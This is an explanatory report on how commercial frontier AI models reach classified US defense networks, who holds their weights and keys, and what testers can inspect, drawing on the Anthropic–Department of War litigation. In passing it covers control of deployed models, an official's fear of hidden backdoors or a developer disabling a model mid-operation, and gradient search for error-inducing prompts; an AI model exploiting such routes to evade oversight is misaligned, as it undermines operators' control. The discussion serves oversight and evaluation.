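# Evaluation access to commercial frontier AI models hosted on classified government clouds

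## What does it mean to run a commercial AI model on a classified government cloud?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Private companies train these models, and American defense and intelligence agencies have used them since 2024. Some now run on networks that carry classified information. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other firms. Evaluation access is what testers can do with such a model, from reading about it to examining its internal workings.

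A copy of a model can run on a server inside a government enclave, a computing environment accredited for classified data and separated from the public internet, while the government's testers can only type prompts and read the replies. The best public evidence about such an arrangement comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic filed after the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recorded unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was running on the department's systems. Lin described testing in which cloud companies and the department sent Claude prompts that imitate real work and compared its replies with baselines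 and human answers. Her account does not mention anyone examining the model's internals.

At a hearing on July 30, 2026, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, contrasted frontier models with a rifle, which a buyer can take apart and check against the specification. He argued that the models are so large and opaque that the department cannot inspect them in the same way. (Parloff (2026) paraphrases the argument in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live blog of the hearing.) The argument is mostly about opacity, which would remain even if the department had a complete copy of the model, because it would have billions of numbers and no explanation of what they do. A tester who cannot access the numbers at all has a more ordinary problem, which a contract or a change of permissions could solve.

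Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's petitions in a parallel case under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The litigation is still open, and the technical description is firmer than the rulings. The description came largely from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it before Lin and relied on the part about testing. It covers only Claude.

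### One prompt, from the analyst's screen and back

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a file of numbers learned when the developer trained it. A much smaller body of code does arithmetic with these numbers. Running that code on new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

Suppose an analyst on a secret network pastes a field report into an application and asks for a two-sentence summary. An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into software the military uses, often makes such applications. The application adds standing instructions, and perhaps other documents, and sends everything to an endpoint, the interface through which a server accepts prompts and returns outputs. The server checks that the sender has permission, then splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers.

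On the processors that hold the weights, the code passes those lists through a long series of layers and combines them with the weights at each one. Engineers call the intermediate results activations; they are the model's internal activity. Out of the last layer comes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

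The sum runs over all tokens *j*. *T* is the temperature, which the operator of the endpoint can fix or let the user set. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The endpoint then returns the text to the application, which displays it on the screen.

An analyst who queries the model uses its weights without receiving them. An administrator can let an account call the endpoint without giving it access to the storage that holds the weight file. This would still be true if the server were in the analyst's own building.

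### Secret and top-secret clouds

A cloud is computing capacity that one organization runs and others use over a network. The Pentagon assigns clouds an impact level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, along with unclassified national security systems. Level 6, or IL6, covers classified information up to secret.

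At IL6, the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from the rest of its business. Users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the military's secret network. DISA expects this cloud to be an exact or close copy of the one the company sells commercially. An "air-gapped" environment has no connection to the public internet. Software and model files enter it only by controlled transfer, and the developer cannot monitor its customers' use online as it usually does. For example, Claude Gov, the government variant of Claude, has a monitoring feature that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

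"IL7" is a looser term than "IL6". DISA's January 2025 guide has no such level and does not cover missions above secret. The term appears in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement, which named both IL6 and IL7 as destinations for the new models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and Federal News Network describes it as "highly restricted data". So, unlike a claim about IL6, a claim that a model is "approved for IL7" does not refer to a list of requirements published in that guide. The intelligence agencies have approved their own clouds above secret, but DISA gives outsiders who want to know how those clouds are accredited only the address of an office under the Pentagon's chief information officer.

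At classification levels up to secret, a commercial cloud service needs two authorizations. First, an independent assessor checks the service against a catalogue of security controls, and DISA, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization, which applies to that particular service and not to the company that sells it. Then an official at the organization that wants to use the service weighs the risk to the organization's mission and formally accepts it by signing an authorization to operate.

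The controls cover background investigations of the provider's staff, administrators' credentials, the separation of data at different levels, penetration testing, system changes, tracking of known weaknesses, disposal of old storage, and incident reporting. DISA ranks a vulnerability by whether exploiting it could cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. The controls do not test what a model writes. DISA does not state this exclusion, but it follows from the controls' purpose.

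A security assessment can miss faults that matter to users. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some staff prompts because of restrictions meant for the general public. An assessor working through security controls would have had no reason to find this problem, since it was not a leak, an outage or a break-in. The same year, Claude received authorization at FedRAMP High, the top tier of the civilian government's cloud security program, and at impact levels 4 and 5. The authorization determined how sensitive the data in a prompt could be, but not how good the answer would be. The department relied on the prompt-based evaluations described in Lin's order to judge that, and these took place alongside security testing before each new Claude model went into operational use.

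Accreditation also divides responsibility between the provider and the customer according to what the customer rents. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), if the customer rents infrastructure, the provider is responsible for the physical hardware and the military customer for everything installed on it. If the customer rents a platform, the provider is also responsible for the operating system. If the customer rents finished software as a service, the provider is responsible for the application too, and the customer only configures how its people use it. The DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) likewise makes the customer responsible for the cybersecurity of any software it hosts in the cloud.

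The difference between renting machines and subscribing to a finished service matters more for an AI model than for a payroll program. An agency that loads a weight file onto rented machines has the file, while one that subscribes to a finished model service has only an endpoint and some settings, even at the same impact level and in the same data center.

### The ladder of evaluation access

Researchers who study outside audits of AI companies classify a tester's access to a model by level. The lowest is black-box access, which lets the tester only send inputs and see outputs. The highest is white-box access, which lets the tester read the model's weights and internal activity and run their own analyses on them. Anything in between is called grey-box access. The table applies a finer version of this scale to one concern, that a model summarizing field reports will change "possible" to "confirmed".

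| Rung | What the tester has | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The developer's test reports and descriptions of the model | Find out whether the developer ever tested summaries of this kind, and on which version |
| Black-box prompts | Inputs and outputs | Submit 500 reports with known answers and count the summaries that overstate certainty |
| Probabilities or settings | Token probabilities, or control of temperature | Measure how close the model came to "confirmed" where it wrote "possible" |
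| Fine-tuning | Further training on the tester's own examples | Train on a few hundred careful summaries and see how readily the fault disappears |
| Internal activity | Activations during a run | Check whether cautious and confident reports produce different activations even when the summaries match |
| Full white-box | Weights, architecture, activations and gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output | Use gradients to search for wordings that bring on the error |

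Even the small step from the second rung to the third changes the tester's work. Suppose that, at the crucial point in a summary, the model gives "possible" a score of 2 and "confirmed" a score of 1, and all other tokens are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "confirmed" a probability of 27%. A tester with token probabilities can read that number from a single run, while a tester with only prompts sees one word per run and, after 100 runs, still has an estimate with a standard error of more than four percentage points. If the endpoint's operator has set the temperature to 0.5, the probability of "confirmed" falls to 12%, and a tester who doesn't know the setting will overestimate how careful the model would be at a temperature of 1.

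The levels of access have no agreed boundaries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early source for the scheme, counts the ability to fine-tune as part of white-box access, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) repeats that definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code, logs and internal documents. The disagreement arises because a company can offer fine-tuning through an endpoint, accepting the customer's examples and keeping the altered weights to itself, so a tester may be able to fine-tune a model without having the higher levels of access.

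Black-box access varies too. Charnock and colleagues use the term even when testers can read the model's written-out reasoning, or when the developer supplies a version trained without refusals. Both give testers much more than an ordinary user gets. They also treat technical information and time separately from access to the model. This is sensible, since a tester with rich access but only three days to use it may learn less than one who can only send prompts but has a month.

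De facto white-box access is near the top of the range and suits owners who want to keep their models secret. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the ability to run arbitrary processes on a system indirectly, without copying its parameters. Testers would hand over their analysis code, someone else would run it where the weights are stored, and the testers would get the results back. An agency could in principle examine a model's activations this way without ever holding the weights.

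All of this literature is about commercial audits, where the developer usually controls the machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside testers in these audits often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. The same levels of access apply inside a classified enclave, but the developer may no longer be the one who can grant deeper access.

### Four things "access" can mean

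The word "access" caused trouble in the Anthropic case. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, the government's main justification for the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, which is access in the sense of live control. By the summer the government had dropped that argument and was instead arguing about what Anthropic might build into the next version before delivery. At the hearing Harlow still spoke of the company's "privileged access" to its models, and Anthropic's lawyer replied that every frontier developer has it. Both could be right, because a company that trained a model knows and controls things about it whether or not it can reach the copy in the enclave.

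*Use* is the right to send prompts and act on the outputs. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about use. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that those bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the Pentagon had won its clause, its testers could have asked Claude more kinds of questions, but they would still have had only black-box access.

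*Custody* is physical or administrative control of the machines that hold a model's weights and the keys to them. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, so the developer lacks control of that copy. The department's evaluators may lack it too, because a cloud company or an integrator can control access to the weights.

An *inspection right* is a legal right to examine something, which is separate from a right to use it. A cloud company may lack this right even for a file it stores, if its contract forbids opening the file. An agency that has the right may still need the host's engineers to spend time helping it inspect.

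*Control of updates* is the power to decide which version of a model runs and when to replace it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude cannot be updated like conventional software, and Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. An agency might be able to refuse the replacement without knowing anything about its weights. After an update, an evaluator who had spent months with full white-box access to the old model would have detailed findings about a model no longer in use.

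## How do the models get onto classified networks, and who holds the weights there?

A commercial model normally stays in a data center that its users reach over the internet. When Microsoft first offered OpenAI's models to government customers, agencies on its unclassified government cloud sent their prompts to its commercial cloud, where Microsoft said such models ran at the time. Prompts cannot leave an air-gapped network, so someone has to bring a copy of the model onto it.

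A copy of a model's weights is small enough to carry by hand. Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once the weights are on the classified network, what an evaluator can do with them depends mostly on who administers the servers and who controls the encryption keys. These arrangements vary by developer, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others.

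### Deployments from 2024 to 2026

On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its air-gapped top-secret cloud. The work had taken about 18 months, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Pentagon officials could not use the model yet because the service still needed accreditation. The accreditation took until January 2025. Also in 2024, Anthropic made a deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) that brought Claude onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026).

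On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task. CDAO (2025) did not mention classified hosting in the announcement, so the awards are not evidence that all four companies had models on classified networks that summer.

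Efforts to put models on classified networks sped up in 2026. In a January 12 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised the world's leading models "on every unclassified and classified network" in the department, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). By February 23, xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, according to a defense official cited in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. In *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, Abdullahi describes OpenAI's arrangement as cloud-only and reports that the Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude.

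Press accounts disagree about whether Claude had been the only model on the military's classified systems until then. Axios called it the only one available on the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work, but by that time Microsoft had held authorizations for OpenAI's models at every classification level for a year. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* claimed more narrowly that, among the companies that first supplied GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, only Anthropic also had models in the department's classified workflows. This version is probably the accurate one, because an agency authorized to use a service may still build nothing on it. That gap between authorization and use would also explain why news reports call Anthropic the first company onto the Pentagon's classified systems, even though Microsoft had GPT-4 behind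 an air gap in May 2024.

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had bought xAI earlier that year, according to Scientific American. The list includes both model developers and hosts, so eight agreements do not mean eight new models. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was now approved for networks at the secret level and above. DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all eight companies had authorization or some were still working toward it, and the Pentagon did not answer its request for more information. The department's statement that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" fits DefenseScoop's account better. The department did not say whose servers would run which model.

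Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude. On September 10, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. That would be about a month later than the original six-month schedule. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also said all the work on Palantir's platforms had moved months earlier. The 90% figure is a spoken estimate from one side of a lawsuit, and it has no stated unit, so it could refer to systems, users or prompts.

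### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft runs secret and top-secret versions of its Azure cloud and sells access to OpenAI's models there through a service called Azure OpenAI. In September 2024 DISA approved the service for unclassified work at impact levels 4 and 5. Early in 2025 it received authorization for top-secret work under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for accepting the risks of an information system. DISA's approval at impact level 6, for secret data, followed in February, according to Microsoft (2025). FedScoop reported that by January 2025 agencies could use GPT-4o for top-secret work, as well as the GPT-4 that Microsoft had announced in May 2024.

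Microsoft presented the 2024 deployment as its own work, so it probably moved the weights onto the classified network, but the announcement does not document how the files crossed the air gap. Customers of the unclassified government service send prompts through a REST API, a standard way for one program to make requests of another. The classified service probably works the same way, at least at IL6, since DISA expects secret clouds to mirror commercial ones. An API lets a tester use a script to submit thousands of prompts overnight, but it returns only what the host has decided to expose.

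Neither authorization establishes who controls the encryption key to the weights. A host normally stores a weight file in encrypted form and decrypts it with a key when it loads the model, because the processors need the unencrypted numbers to run it. So Microsoft's systems must at least be able to use the key to OpenAI's weights, whoever formally controls it. A Microsoft engineer still might not be able to open the file, because the key may be usable only by the software that loads the model, and some processors encrypt their working memory so that the machine's administrators can't read it.

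Agencies can also load models themselves on the same top-secret cloud. According to Microsoft (2025), Azure Machine Learning, which lets customers train and deploy open-source models or bring in their own, received top-secret authorization in January 2025 along with Azure OpenAI and 24 other Microsoft products. An agency that loads a model this way has the weight file, unlike one that uses Azure OpenAI. An evaluator who knows only that a model "runs on Azure Top Secret" therefore does not know whether anyone in the agency has the weights.

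### How Amazon Bedrock keeps weights from both sides

AWS sells access to models from several developers, including Anthropic, through a managed service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* describes how Bedrock's design shuts out both the developer and the customer.

The central part is what AWS calls a Model Deployment Account. An AWS account is a container for machines, files and permissions, with its own boundary. AWS keeps one deployment account for each developer in every Region (a separate group of data centers) that offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team owns and operates all of these accounts.

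A model reaches its customers in these steps:

1. The developer delivers the model to AWS.
2. Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software and puts it in that developer's deployment account.
3. A customer, working from a separate account of its own, sends a prompt to Bedrock's endpoint.
4. The model runs in the deployment account, and Bedrock sends the reply back to the customer.

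The developer has no access to the deployment account after the second step, so it cannot read Bedrock's logs or see prompts and replies. Traffic between customer and model stays on Amazon's network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

Suppose a defense tester wants to check whether cautious and confident field reports produce different activations in Claude. The administrator of the agency's AWS account has the broadest permissions on the customer's side, and can decide who may call the model, encrypt the agency's data and turn on CloudTrail, which records who did what in the account. But the administrator cannot give the tester access to the activations, because they are produced in a deployment account that belongs to AWS. Anthropic's researchers know how to run the test, but they cannot get into the deployment account either. The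 Bedrock team could presumably run the analysis for the tester, but it would need a reason to do so, suitable tools, and permission under its contract with Anthropic.

AWS copies both inference and training software into the account. If a host can train a developer's model there, it may be able to offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights or involving the developer each time. The design therefore does not technically restrict customers to prompts. They can use any operation that the host builds into the endpoint and the developer agrees to.

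Bedrock customers can hold some encryption keys, but these protect their own data and would not let an agency decrypt the model weights. Poolside, a developer whose models also run on Bedrock, says that prompts and replies travel encrypted under keys the customer manages. The models are stored encrypted in the deployment account, and AWS does not say in its data protection documentation who controls the keys to them.

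The phrase "zero operator access," which AWS uses in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* to describe how Bedrock protects data, has a similar limit. AWS says that no human has access to customers' inputs and outputs in its automated abuse detection, although it may store or review them in certain limited circumstances. This promise covers prompts and replies, not whether anyone at AWS can read a developer's weights.

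It is uncertain whether any of this applies to Amazon's classified Regions. AWS says the deployment accounts exist "in each AWS Region where Amazon Bedrock is available" but does not name the secret or top-secret Regions. Taken literally, that includes any classified Region that offers Bedrock. DISA also prefers close copies of the commercial cloud, so a secret Region would probably follow the same design. But AWS warns in the European edition of its documentation that services may vary by Region, and an air-gapped Region is an obvious place for exceptions. AWS confirms that Claude, Grok and OpenAI models are available through Bedrock in GovCloud, but GovCloud is for sensitive unclassified work.

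Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed Claude model is consistent with the Bedrock design. Other designs would also shut the developer out, including a server in a locked room with no outside connection, so it is only a reasonable guess that the military's copies of Claude have been in accounts of this kind.

### Palantir's place between Claude and its users

Soldiers and analysts used Claude inside Palantir's software, mainly the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Few would have seen Bedrock itself. In July 2025, CDAO listed Maven among the data platforms with AI models embedded in them.

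Fortune says that Palantir and AWS operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude, but it doesn't separate the two companies' roles. AWS presumably supplied the machines and Palantir the application, but either company could have held the weights. If Palantir called a managed service such as Bedrock, AWS held the weights and Palantir had only an endpoint, like any other customer. If Palantir rented bare machines from AWS and installed Claude on them, the weights were in Palantir's account, under its administrators. An agency that wanted to do more than send prompts would have had to ask AWS in the first case and Palantir in the second.

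An integrator's application can add its own material to each prompt, so a black-box tester who works through the Maven screen is testing the application and the model together. If a summary overstates its evidence, either could be the cause. To separate them, the tester also needs direct access to the model's endpoint.

Not every government user has API access. At a conference in September 2026, an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API and no way to build agents. (The department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May, so permissions may differ between users.) GenAI.mil is unclassified, but the complaint shows how much "black-box access" can vary. A tester with an API can run 500 reports through a model with a short script, but one with only a chat window has to paste them in one at a time.

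The Pentagon kept Maven when it dropped Claude, but changed the models Maven uses. By September 2026, Maven users had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. These are an official's impressions of user opinion, not test results. The ChatGPT on Maven may not be the copy on Microsoft's classified cloud, because OpenAI has its own agreement with the Pentagon and its models are also on other clouds.

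### Gemini on Google's hardware

Google develops Gemini and also runs a cloud, so a barrier between developer and host like the one in Bedrock would have to separate parts of the same company. Google also sells air-gapped hardware that runs its cloud software on a customer's premises. An agency could have the machines that hold Gemini's weights in its own building and still be able to use the model only through an endpoint, if Google's software controls the storage and the keys. Google could also lose all contact with that copy of the model once the hardware is installed.

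Less is known about what the Pentagon has installed. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a special version of Gemini cleared for impact level 5. That service is unclassified. Google was reportedly close to a deal for classified use around the beginning of March 2026, and it was among the eight companies in the department's May 1 announcement. The department did not say there whether Gemini would run on the air-gapped hardware, in a Google data center or on another company's cloud. The answer can't be inferred from the level 5 service, because a provider may use a quite different arrangement for secret data.

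### Grok's undisclosed host

The host of the Pentagon's classified copy of Grok is undisclosed. The date Grok went into classified use is also uncertain. Claw Times, an unsigned news site and a weak source, cited department statements from around March 2026 that Grok had been "onboarded" to classified infrastructure but was "not yet being used" there. By June the government was telling a federal court that the military relied on Grok.

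In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI for running gas turbines without Clean Air Act permits at Colossus 2, its data center near the Tennessee-Mississippi border. On June 16 the Justice Department moved to intervene and have the suit dismissed (Coleman 2026, *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*). To support the motion, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, testified that a "Grok Gov Model" was already operating within Project Maven, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

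News stories have garbled two of the government's claims. The government's memo, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes Grok as one of four proprietary models that could support national security applications, and one of three that can support "mission-critical operations" on secret and top-secret networks. Tom's Hardware combined the two counts and reported four models on classified networks. Latitude Media reported that the filing credited xAI's models with helping U.S. forces use more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours during the strikes on Iran in early 2026, but in eWeek's quotation, Stanley credits the Maven Smart Systems. Maven ran on Claude before it moved to other models, so the quotation does not establish that Grok was on a classified network during the strikes.

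According to a Tom's Hardware headline, the Grok model runs at Colossus 2, which would mean that the developer hosts it. The filing, at least as Latitude Media quotes it, does not state this. The quoted passage is about what would happen "if xAI is hindered from continuing to improve and upgrade Grok," which concerns training the next version. The volume of use is not evidence that Grok runs at Colossus 2 either, because the Pentagon uses almost 2 billion Grok tokens a day, or about 23,000 a second on average, and a tiny fraction of a data center that size could handle them. A power cut at Colossus 2 could delay the Pentagon's next version of Grok without affecting the one it already has.

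Oracle is the most plausible outside host. On January 13, 2026, it announced that its generative AI service was generally available in its top-secret cloud regions, according to Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle's Top Secret Classified regions*. Oracle wrote that its work with developers such as xAI brings the latest models to its classified regions, naming Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Oracle says those regions are air-gapped and serve defense and intelligence customers at the secret and top-secret levels. But on March 31, Guerra (2026) wrote in *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers* that Oracle "plans to offer" Grok to government customers. Either the January statement described a collaboration that had not yet produced a usable service, or the March plan concerned other regions. Even if Grok is available in Oracle's classified regions,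 the Pentagon may get it from somewhere else.

The unclassified versions of Grok do not show where the classified one is hosted. Grok is on Bedrock in GovCloud, and the Department of War offers "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" on GenAI.mil at impact level 5, but each version may have a different host. This matters to evaluators because, if Oracle runs the classified copy, xAI may be as cut off from it as Anthropic is from Claude. If SpaceX runs it on its own servers, the developer has custody of the weights, and none of Lin's findings about Claude can be assumed to hold for Grok.

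### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI's models run on Los Alamos National Laboratory's own supercomputer, Venado, in New Mexico. The laboratory works on nuclear weapons and belongs to the Department of Energy, and the contractor Triad National Security manages it. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with one suited to AI.

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado would receive one of OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment but does not explain Microsoft's role. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado would then move to a classified network and serve researchers from Los Alamos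 and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with an armed escort in May 2025, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited Los Alamos in January 2026, after the delivery, and did not name a witness. Later versions of the story, such as a post by van der Weij, quote the same passage and do not independently confirm it. The account is consistent with Los Alamos National Laboratory's (2025) announcement on August 28 that o3 was running on Venado.

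The weights arrived before Venado was classified. The machine did general scientific research until August 2025, and its move to the secure network cut off several of those projects. The guards in May were therefore probably protecting OpenAI's trade secrets more than government secrets.

Once the model was running, users talked to it from their desktop computers, much as the public talks to ChatGPT. So most scientists at the three laboratories seem to have ordinary black-box access to a model whose weights are on the laboratory's own machine.

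The laboratory very probably has custody of the weights, but whether any of its staff may read them is not public. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI addressed this in their announcements, and Keating did not report on it. Staff may be able to read them, because the people who administer a supercomputer normally control its storage and memory, and o3 cannot run on Venado unless Venado can decrypt the weights. But OpenAI may have installed software that keeps the decrypted weights away from administrators, or the agreement may forbid staff to look. OpenAI sent the weights with an armed escort, so it is unlikely to have left the question of staff access unsettled.

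OpenAI gave Los Alamos the model weights and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on AI safety with OpenAI's security-cleared researchers. The laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on assessing the reasoning of the earlier o1 model and on the risk that advanced models could help someone make a bioweapon. Because it has staff with this experience and its own processors, Los Alamos is better placed than most government customers to do white-box research on a frontier model, if it has permission.

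Los Alamos has its own agreement with OpenAI under a different department, so its terms do not automatically apply to the Pentagon. If OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is cloud-only, it seems not to cover an installation like Venado. Los Alamos planned to bring two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, into service in the summer of 2026, one of them for weapons research. The plans Keating describes do not specify which models will run on them.

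### The routes compared

| Route | Who has custody of the weights | Who controls the keys to the weights | What the customer can touch | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure's secret and top-secret clouds | Microsoft, as operator of the servers | Not established; Microsoft's systems must be able to use them | An endpoint, probably through an API | How the weights crossed the air gap; whether any Microsoft staff can open the files |
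| Claude on Amazon's cloud, through Palantir (the Pentagon expected to finish leaving it by the end of September 2026) | AWS if the set-up followed Bedrock's design; Palantir if it installed the model itself | Not stated in AWS's data protection documentation | Palantir's applications, and possibly an endpoint | Whether the classified Regions use Bedrock's deployment accounts |
| Gemini for classified use | Google or the customer, depending on where the machines are | Not established | Not established for classified use; GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified service | Whether the Pentagon's copy runs on Google's air-gapped hardware |
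| Grok for classified use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Maven, according to sworn testimony | The host, which could be Oracle, SpaceX or another company |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Very probably Los Alamos, through the contractor that manages it | Undisclosed | A chat interface on desktop computers | Whether staff may read the weights; what Microsoft did |

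## Who controls updates, and can the vendor change or switch off a deployed model?

After a host loads a model's weights onto servers inside an enclave, the model stays the same until someone replaces them. Anthropic does not do this for Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its only part in deploying a model on the military's systems is to provide it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The government did not contest that the Pentagon decides when a new version of Claude goes into service, but only Anthropic can train that version. The Pentagon's case against the company was first based on a fear that Anthropic would switch off the copy the military was using, and later on what Anthropic might put into the next version.

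### Why a deployed model stays the same

During training, software compares the model's output with a target, measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form, each nudge is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here *w* stands for the weights and *L(w)* for the error. The gradient ∇*L(w)* points in the direction that increases the error fastest, and *η* sets the size of the training step. Inference has no such step, so prompts do not change the weights, however many the model receives. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told Judge Lin's court in a declaration that a deployed model cannot "degrade or change" on its own.

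Users may notice changes in a model's replies that the developer did not cause. The same prompt can produce two different summaries because the software samples tokens at random. An integrator can rewrite the application's system prompt. A host can change the temperature or load a compressed copy with lower-precision weights. A tester who sees only prompts and replies could mistake any of these differences for a new model.

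A fixed model does get worse in one respect, because it gets no new data as the world changes. If an army fields a new drone in June, a model trained in April won't recognize the name in a July field report, even though its weights haven't changed. Engineers often call this drift. An application can compensate for a while by adding current documents to each prompt, but eventually its users will want a newer model. In his case against Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael used "drift" differently, to mean a risk that Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. That would require Anthropic to train the installed copy, which it can't reach.

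### How a new Claude replaces an old one

A software company can often fix a fault by changing a few lines of code, but no line of code in a model makes it overstate certainty. If the department's testers complain that Claude turns "possible" into "confirmed", Anthropic can train a complete replacement to correct that fault. The new model will differ from the old one in many other ways too, and the department has to accept all the differences or none.

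Ramasamy was describing only how Anthropic supplies Claude. Developers can also update a model without replacing it. For example, a developer could send an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model. Someone inside the enclave would still have to install the adapter before it had any effect.

| Step | Who carries it out | Who can delay or refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic |
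| Delivery | Anthropic, to the department or a prime contractor | Anthropic; the recipient can also decline the file |
| Testing | The department and outside cloud companies | The department, and presumably the cloud companies |
| Approval for operational use | The department | The department |
| Installation | Probably the host or the integrator | The department, and whoever runs the servers |
| Removal of the old version | Probably the host or the integrator | The department, and whoever runs the servers |

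Lin's order supports the first four steps, while the last two rows are an inference from who runs the servers. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise the tests, but responds to the department's feedback and requests at that stage. It can therefore stop a replacement only before delivery. The department can refuse a model it has received, but it needs Anthropic to train any new one.

### The memorandum of March 2 and the "kill switch"

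On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company refused. On February 27, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the technical justification for the designation on Monday, March 2.

Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He said Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. In his view, the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

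Michael did not explain how Anthropic would do this, and Lin found not even an outline of the means in the administrative record. To shut down a model remotely, the developer would need some route to the machine. It could have a network connection into the enclave and an account with control over the servers. Or the delivered software could check in with the developer periodically and stop if it got no response, as some licensed software does, but on an air-gapped network it would stop almost at once. Ramasamy answered that after delivery Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts.

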